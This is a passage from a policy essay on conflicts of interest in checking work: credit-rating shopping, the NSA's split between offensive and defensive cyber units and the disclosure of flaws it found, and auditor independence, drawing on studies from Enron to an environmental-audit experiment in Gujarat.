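| Agencies consulted | Standard deviation of 0.5 notches | 1 notch | 2 notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

Publishing two ratings helps only partly. If the issuer drops the lowest of three, the average of the other two is still about 0.42 notches too high. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted, but they often don't know. An AI developer could get the same effect by commissioning three safety tests and publishing the most reassuring one.

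Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models this mechanism. Honest agencies give similar ratings to simple bonds, so issuers gain little by shopping, but they gain more when a bond is complex because the agencies' opinions differ more. This may help to explain why ratings failed so badly on complicated mortgage products, even if most analysts were honest. In the model, more competition makes the bias worse because it gives the issuer more opinions to choose from.

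*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), models rating agencies that can inflate ratings to win business, at the risk of losing their reputation later. Inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when fees are high and defaults rare, and when more investors take ratings on trust. A monopoly can be more efficient than competing agencies, because issuers can't shop around for a better rating.

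Shopping also gives the agencies a reason to loosen their standards. If two agencies' errors each have a standard deviation of one notch, and issuers always hire the one with the higher rating, an agency half a notch stricter than the other wins about 36% of the deals instead of half. Its managers might then relax the method for what seem to be good technical reasons. This could happen even if the analysts applied the new method honestly and never spoke to a salesperson.

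### What the data on ratings show

S&P began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1974, several years after Moody's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with lower credit quality or from which S&P could expect higher fees.

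Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in the economy can't easily explain the result. The result is good evidence that the source of the fee affected ratings, at least in the 1970s. It doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too strict when investors paid.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines Fitch's growth as a competitor to S&P and Moody's, which had dominated the market for decades. Where Fitch's market share grew more, S&P and Moody's issued higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. If the two agencies had only been correcting ratings that were too strict, their predictions should have improved.

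Ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew, but it is less certain that Fitch's growth caused the rise. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link and argued that differences between industries explained the higher ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by a pool of other debts. They compared the share of each CDO that one leading agency rated AAA with the share its main model supported. The agency often raised the AAA share above the model's result, and it made larger adjustments when the model supported a smaller share. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for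 AA.

An adjustment can be legitimate, because an experienced analyst may see something the model omits. But if the adjustments had contained useful information, the CDOs that received them should have performed better. The study can't show whether sales staff asked for the adjustments or analysts made them unprompted to keep clients. A barrier would help only in the first case.

### The proposal to assign agencies

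In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gives each structured product its first rating. The issuer would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient agency by choosing it for the next job.

The Senate passed the proposal, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC then had to introduce the assignment system unless it determined that an alternative would serve investors and the public better.

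The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (December 2012) warned that issuers could still shop for ratings by hiring further agencies to supplement the assigned one. It added that some agencies might refuse to take part, and that even wide participation might not change how the market worked. The law firm Orrick notes that the study also considered two alternatives, changing the data-sharing programme and paying agencies differently. The report recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) read this as a request for more research before any decision.

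The warning about shopping is weaker if the assigned rating is always public, because an issuer can then add a more favourable rating but can't hide the assigned one. In the example with three honest agencies, the assigned rating would still be right on average, and investors could ignore the others.

Motivating the agencies is harder. An agency that gets work regardless of performance has little reason to do good work, so the board would have to reward accuracy. Accuracy is hard to judge because AAA bonds rarely default, and a bad rating may not become apparent until a recession years later. The board might also come under political pressure from the agencies it assigns work to, or investors might treat its choice of agency as a government guarantee.

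One alternative would let the issuer keep choosing the agency. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro suggested that agencies collect their fee before proposing a rating, and that every rating become public. The first measure removes the agency's reward for a high rating on that deal, and the second prevents the issuer from hiding a low one. Neither stops an issuer from taking its next deal to a more generous agency.

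The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013. Its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* lists panels on assignment, unsolicited ratings and other ways to pay for ratings. The SEC has not introduced an assignment system since, although random assignment has been tested in the field with environmental auditors. In 2014 the SEC instead adopted the bar on sales influence, which left issuers free to choose their agency.

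## Offensive and defensive units in intelligence agencies

Analysts in banks and rating agencies come under financial pressure. An intelligence agency can face a similar conflict without a financial motive, because some of its staff break into computers and others protect them. At the US National Security Agency (NSA), signals intelligence staff intercept foreign communications, often by hacking foreign systems, while information assurance staff protect American systems. By the NSA's own account, these include all classified government networks and the president's nuclear command system.

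Each mission had its own directorate until 2016. This was awkward because part of the defensive directorate's job was to discover software flaws and part of the offensive directorate's job was to exploit them (Lyngaas, 2016).

Offensive and defensive missions conflicted less when armies used their own equipment. According to the President's Review Group, a panel that examined US surveillance in 2013, the military could once order its staff to fix a weakness in secret while spies kept using it abroad. Soldiers, companies and foreign targets now use much of the same commercial software. A repair has to reach many private owners, and it usually alerts adversaries too. The NSA therefore often has to choose between using a flaw and having it fixed.

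### A flaw in Windows

The best-known example is a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file and printer sharing that let an attacker take control of a computer without a password. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years, with a tool called EternalBlue. Former officials told the paper that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary, and that staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

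If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw, a patch would have protected Windows users everywhere, including the US government, but the NSA would have lost access to any foreign target that installed it. Keeping the flaw secret left Windows users exposed to anyone else who found it or stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it.

A group called the Shadow Brokers began leaking stolen NSA hacking tools in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue. In May, hackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that reached about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England.

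The patch was two months old by then, so slow patching was partly to blame. An earlier warning would still have given hospitals years to install it. Outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the intelligence the NSA would have lost, because the intelligence is secret.

Theft aside, the danger of keeping a flaw secret depends on how often someone else finds the same one. In a 2017 study of about 200 exploits from a private stockpile, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a rate of 15% to 20% from thousands of publicly reported flaws. If the yearly rate r stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is 1 − (1 − r)⁵, which is 25% on RAND's estimate and 56% to 67% on the other. Flaws in a private stockpile may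 be harder to find than ordinary ones, which could explain much of the difference.

### The Dual_EC random-number standard

The NSA also faced the more serious accusation that it had planted a flaw. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, approved several random-number generators, including Dual_EC, which came from the NSA.

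Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, then takes its next secret number from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

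d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and a single output reveals the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the weakness in Dual_EC in 2007 without accusing anyone of creating it deliberately. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, appeared to confirm that the weakness was deliberate. NIST advised against using Dual_EC and later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

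The mathematics proves that a back door was possible, and the reported memos are strong evidence that the NSA wanted one. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it held the number d. The Review Group wrote that it knew of no government-created vulnerability in widely available commercial software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. That statement does not rule out a back door that only the NSA could open. Curtis Dukes, then head of the agency's defensive directorate, told FCW (2016) that the NSA "does not intentionally weaken cryptographic standards", but would not comment on whether it had weakened this one.

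An intruder can also take over a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised changes in its firewall software, which used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

The loss of trust later spread to the NSA's defensive work. When the agency proposed two new encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards, delegates from allied countries resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that some feared the NSA was promoting them because it knew how to break them. Nobody had published a practical attack on either, but the international standards body rejected both in 2018.

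### The proposed split and the merger

Obama had appointed the Review Group after Snowden's leaks. In December 2013 the group recommended turning the defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Department of Defense. The administration did not adopt the proposal. The group had also wanted to separate the NSA from US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, but the administration decided that month to keep one officer in charge of both.

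The NSA then moved in the opposite direction, and emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) criticised it for doing so. The agency's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said in January 2016 that building "walls of granite" between the offensive and defensive sides was the wrong way to work, according to Fortune (2016). A month later the NSA (2016) announced NSA21, a two-year reorganisation into six directorates that it said would leave both core missions "unchanged".

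A new Directorate of Operations combined the operational parts of both sides. MeriTalk's *The Situation Report* reported that roughly 3,000 information assurance staff were moving there. Some defensive work went to another new directorate, Capabilities. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* quoted Dukes assuring reporters that "the mission will continue".

The defensive side soon had its own directorate again. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported in July that the NSA would open a cybersecurity directorate under Anne Neuberger that October. It had a broader role than the previous directorate but remained inside the NSA.

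### The case for integration

Supporters of integration argue that people who attack systems understand better how to defend them. The NSA describes its missions as complementary for this reason, and the Review Group agreed that experts learn from doing both. But the group believed that two separate agencies could and must still collaborate. They could exchange staff, for example. Secrecy would be the harder problem, since an agency may share less about its methods with an outside body than with its own staff.

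Experts are also scarce. Lyngaas reported concerns that the defensive directorate had too few people to handle the constant stream of new flaws. A merged agency can move staff to wherever they are most needed, but its managers can also move people away from defence. If a spying operation needs ten specialists this week, managers will probably postpone a routine security review that can wait.

Rogers's main concern was speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016) quoted him as saying that the agency had to be "flat" and "agile". A spy who sees a foreign hacker preparing an attack can warn a defender at once if they work on the same team, but two separate agencies could also set up a fast channel for warnings. A merger also doesn't speed up the slowest step, which is often getting thousands of private owners to install a patch.

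### The case for separation

The Review Group's first argument was that staff who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to patch it. A separate agency for defence would give defenders a leader who is not also responsible for spying, but the conflict would remain because the government would still want both the intelligence and the patch. Defenders could argue only for patching flaws they knew about, and a separate agency might never hear of those the spies had found.

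The second argument concerned outside partners. Most of the software that needs protection belongs to private companies, and the Review Group found that many experts doubted the NSA's commitment to defence. Dukes acknowledged that companies tended to "brand us as NSA", even when they dealt only with his directorate. Henry Farrell wrote in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That’s going to hurt its credibility* that the merger made sense internally but would hurt the agency's credibility with outsiders.

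A new name might not have won the proposed agency much trust, because it would still have belonged to the Department of Defense, which also runs offensive operations. The Review Group would have preferred to put it in the Department of Homeland Security but expected Congress to object. The NSA can also earn trust through its conduct. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and let the company credit it publicly. The NSA therefore sometimes reports flaws so that they can be fixed, but a single case doesn't show how often it does so.

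The third argument was that the stronger mission tends to take priority. Senior managers can see the results of a successful spying operation more easily than those of good defence, which mostly means that nothing happens. Just Security published a call for an independent defensive body so that defensive work would not "wither away" inside the NSA. A small independent agency could also decline, since it would have less money and influence. Another option is to protect funding for defence within one agency. The NSA's two directorates already had separate budgets and oversight, as the Progressive Policy Institute noted, but they were still merged in 2016.

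For most of the years in which the NSA reportedly used the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, it still had a separate defensive directorate. Separating the two units under one director was not enough to get the flaw fixed. It is unknown whether an independent defensive agency would have done better. Germany and France keep their national cyber defence agencies outside their foreign intelligence services, so a full split is at least workable.

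### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government left both the offensive and defensive missions in the NSA but gave some of the hardest decisions to a wider group of agencies. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, these agencies decide together whether to disclose a newly discovered security flaw or keep it secret. An agency's "equity" is its stake in the decision. The process began under Obama, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication to anger over stolen government hacking tools that criminals and others used in large attacks.

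An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The Equities Review Board can approve a consensus or settle a disagreement by vote, and an agency that loses can appeal within the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision at least once a year.

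The board includes the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Justice, Energy and Commerce, as well as the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Private companies have no seat. The NSA sits on the board as part of the Department of Defense and runs the board's secretariat, which handles submissions and keeps records.

The charter lists four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria include how widely the product is used, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. The other three groups cover the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, the risk to American companies, and the effect on relations with other countries. The government discloses the flaw by default, unless it has an overriding interest in using it. The charter does not assign weights to the criteria,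 so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

The published figures are hard to interpret. In 2015 the NSA stated that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that vendors had fixed first. An agency that found 100 flaws, disclosed 91 minor ones and kept nine as powerful as the one in Windows could publish the same percentage. The figure also did not show how long the NSA had used a flaw before disclosing it.

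Congress now requires annual reports. The first public figures, which Senator Ron Wyden obtained, covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. It had considered ten of these in earlier years and kept them secret. The report did not give the number of flaws the government was still keeping secret, so outsiders could not calculate what share had been disclosed.

Some flaws never reach the board because the government sometimes buys hacking tools under contracts that restrict what it can share. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone but said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) also reported criticism from Andi Wilson of the think tank New America that the process rests on executive action alone. Congress has since added the reporting duty, but a president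 can still rewrite the charter.

### The British arrangement

Britain has kept offence and defence together more openly. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 to advise companies and the public, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The NCSC has its own name, public offices and chief executive, but the chief executive answers to GCHQ's director.

GCHQ published its equities process in 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and the Equity Board decides any case the panel cannot agree on. A committee led by the NCSC's chief executive supervises the process.

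| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the process | White House staff, with the NSA as secretariat | GCHQ |
| Who has a say | Ten departments and offices | Intelligence agencies, with other departments on the board |
| Role of the defensive side | One voice among several | Leads the oversight committee |
| Starting position | Disclose unless another interest overrides | Disclosure is in the national interest |
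| Outside check | Annual report to Congress | Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance |

The American process includes more departments with no stake in spying, such as Commerce. The British process gives more authority to the person responsible for defence, although that person still works for a spy agency. Outsiders see too few of either country's decisions to tell which process discloses more of the dangerous flaws.

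### Flaws found by AI

AI may upset the balance between keeping software flaws secret and disclosing them. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, in *After the Flood* (2026), argue that a surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the equities process, which Daniel ran as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. If many people can search the same software with similar models, someone else is more likely to find a secret flaw. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to 50%, a flaw would have only about a 3% chance of staying secret for five years.

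Disclosure also carries a risk, because a government that discloses many flaws at once could give attackers new targets faster than owners can install patches. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. But when an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication.

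The main US policy change so far is a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register). It makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An agency that exploits flaws may therefore get early use of the best tools for finding them. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did in 2025* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed NSA officials.

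The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models, but it does not mention the equities process. A new flaw that the NSA found using one of the models would presumably still have to go through that process. The order does not require the NSA to tell the model's developer what it found.

The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that it is jointly managed by the Treasury, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Gold Eagle is meant to check reports, remove duplicates and pass the flaws to those who can fix them. Its purpose is defensive, but the Department of War is also the NSA's parent department. Companies that report unpatched flaws therefore have to trust the government not to exploit them before they are fixed.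 One security executive warned in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* that such a database would also attract foreign spies.

Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. In late October a CISA official said that the programme was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. A board that gives each agency five days to comment on each flaw could not handle that many. It would need to sort flaws automatically or disclose whole categories by default, and meet only about the few that an agency badly wants to keep secret.

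### What differs for a private company

The NSA's spies and defenders both have a public mandate. Their dispute is mostly what the National Academies committee called a conflict of obligation, although the agency's interest in budgets and prestige can add a conflict of interest. A company that researches threats and sells protection has no public mandate to balance its research against its sales. Its secondary interest is revenue, which should rarely influence how dangerous it judges a flaw to be.

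Security companies can face pressure to disclose flaws, because they often gain by publicising them, whereas a spy agency gains by keeping a flaw secret. Many private researchers also set a deadline for publishing a flaw, which the equities process does not do for flaws the government keeps secret.

A company also has no interagency board. Its research and sales teams can take a dispute to the chief executive, but the chief executive is responsible for revenue. In the American process, the Commerce or State Department can object to keeping a flaw secret without losing any intelligence. Few people inside a company can object without a similar loss, and customers have no vote. A company also doesn't have to report to Congress how many flaws it has kept secret.

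## What makes an auditor independent

A company that does threat research can hire an outsider to check it. People use "audit" for many kinds of checking, which differ in who sets the question, what standard applies, what the examiner can see and who may rely on the answer.

| Activity | Who sets the question | Standard | Access | Who may rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer or the evaluator | Often none, only a score | The model, sometimes only the public version | Anyone who trusts the method |
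| Red-teaming | The client, though testers choose the attacks | None, since the aim is to find weaknesses | The system under attack | Mainly the client |
| Certification | The body that runs the scheme | Published requirements | Whatever the scheme demands | Buyers who see the label |
| Internal audit | The company's managers or board | Company policy and the law | Potentially everything | Managers and the board |
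| Independent audit | The law, a standard or the auditor | An outside standard and the company's own claims | Private records, systems and staff | Investors, regulators and the public |

An evaluation can be part of an audit. If a developer claims that its model can't write working exploits, an auditor might test the model, then read internal records to see whether the developer's own tests contradicted the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires auditors to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information.

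In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes. They call an audit "third-party" if an ostensibly independent body carries it out. But they warn that such an audit may work no differently from one the audited company does itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can examine and faces few consequences afterwards.

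### Six parts of independence

| Part | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who can hire and dismiss the auditor | The client changes auditors after critical reports |
| Payment | Who pays, and whether the fee covers the work | The price is lower than the cost of a proper audit |
| Other sales | What else the auditor sells to the client | Other fees exceed the audit fee |
| Length of relationship | How long the same firm and people have stayed | Findings become milder with each visit |
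| Scope and publication | Who chooses the questions and can change the report | The client can remove findings that aren't secret |
| Inspection | Who re-examines the auditor's work | Nobody has ever repeated a test |

Most audited companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm can survive the loss of one client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping that client. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that these incentives lower audit quality. The evidence is stronger for car inspections. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones.

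An auditor can also lose independence when the company being audited controls the questions or the report. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and communicated the results to the public itself. It also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. Some AI developers have similar influence over outside assessments. A right to redact the report can protect trade secrets or dangerous details, but a broad right also lets the company remove embarrassing findings.

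Rules on independence need someone to enforce them. In January 2000, news broke that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. Bazerman and Lowenstein point out in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that the rule against this was unambiguous and that the partners knew regulators would be looking.

### Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

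Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by more than half a billion dollars.

Andersen's Professional Standards Group was supposed to hold the firm's auditors to the highest standards, but Moore and colleagues report that the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Staff also moved between the two companies, so an auditor might hope to work for Enron one day. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had almost entirely closed.

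The SEC had proposed banning much of this consulting in June 2000. Non-audit work had brought the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits in 1999, and they lobbied hard against the ban. The SEC settled for making companies disclose the fees. Enron disclosed its fees months before it collapsed, which suggests that disclosure alone was too weak.

None of this proves that consulting fees corrupted the Enron audit. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, the industry argued that there was no evidence that consulting had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that proving this is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

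Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It changed several parts of independence but left the company choosing and paying its auditor.

| Part | What the act changed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee | The committee belongs to the audited company |
| Other sales | Auditors may not sell clients bookkeeping, financial system design, internal audit and several other services | Tax services, if the committee approves them |
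| Length of relationship | The lead partner must leave the audit after five years | The firm can stay indefinitely |
| Jobs with clients | A firm must wait a year to audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit | Most other moves |
| Inspection | A new board inspects audit firms | The SEC controls the board's budget and membership |

### Inspecting the auditors

The new board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers and disciplines audit firms, sets standards and inspects audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. If it criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private as long as the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but investors may not learn of a weakness while it exists.

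Inspection seems to improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection produced better audits than those the PCAOB could not inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. Companies also use the results. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* summarises interviews in which the directors who oversee auditors called inspection reports an important consideration.

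In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). That month it also named three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects. That experience is useful for the job, but it also ties him to the industry he regulates.

PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB has also delayed a new standard on firms' quality controls, and its chairman has asked staff to seek comments on which requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). In July it appointed a 12-member council on modernising inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). In August it was planning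 to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The PCAOB brought fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and the SEC has since formed its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer, though the SEC has not said so. This could help, because the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said that firms therefore try to drag them out.

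Britain has tried to reduce the conflict of interest inside audit firms. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, asked the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their business by June 2024. Under "operational separation", each audit practice has its own governance and accounts, and its partners' pay should reflect audit work rather than consulting profits. The council also wanted to end any lasting subsidy between the audit practice and the rest of the firm.

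Each firm still owns both businesses, and clients still pay for their own audits. EY planned to go further and split into two companies worldwide, but abandoned the idea in April 2023 after its American leaders objected.

### Studies of fees and rotation

Researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their reported profits. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew used different measures and found no systematic evidence that these purchases compromised auditors.

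In 2004, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied accounts that companies later had to correct. Companies that had paid their auditors for financial system design or internal audit did not have significantly more corrections, although Sarbanes-Oxley had banned both services. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors, which the act still allowed, had fewer corrections, while those that bought unspecified other services had more.

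The companies in these studies chose which services to buy. A complicated company may need more consulting and also make more mistakes, so a link between consulting and mistakes does not necessarily mean that the auditor was biased. Past fees may also be the wrong thing to measure. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Monika Causholli and others, which found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services in the future. An auditor hoping for a sale may have more reason to please the client than one who has already made it. But another study they cite found that the prospect of future sales did not affect the quality of independent expert reports on takeovers.

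The results on rotation are also mixed. A new auditor is less attached to the client but knows less about it. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits, monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found in 2002 that company accounts were of lower quality in an audit firm's second and third years with a client than in its fourth to eighth, and no worse after nine years or more.

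Replacing only the lead partner keeps more of the firm's knowledge. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found few benefits, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes.

### Bias without intent

Moore and colleagues argue that most bias is unintended. Many rules against conflicts of interest are instead written as if auditors decide whether to give in to the client. In the experiments Moore and colleagues review, people looked for evidence that supported the conclusion they wanted and examined other evidence more critically. Opposing sides did this even when they had read the same information. People were also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's main task is to approve or reject the client's accounts.

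Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor's small concessions to a client can grow. An auditor might accept a borderline practice one year and something slightly worse the next, because objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client might be hiding the problem together. They offer this as a hypothesis about cases like Enron and did not test it.

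The accounting researcher Mark Nelson replied that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that a potential investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

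The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had no fee to lose. They also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form mentioned "independence and bias". The difference appeared anyway, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures.

In a second experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors acted out the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Afterwards the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money if they came close to an expert estimate of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but the effects they reported add up to only about $1 million, while the gap between the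 two averages was $7.8 million.

Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some earned a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business, but the bias did not differ significantly between these groups. In a third experiment, whether advisers had met their clients also made no significant difference. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, split among six conditions, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also gave advisers a side to support, which auditors are not supposed to have. Still, they suggest that a fixed fee is not enough to make an auditor independent if the auditor still sees the audited company as the client.

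### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed auditors' incentives in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

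The rules let an audit firm work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

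- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", repeating a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

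The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system to compare the two. There, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
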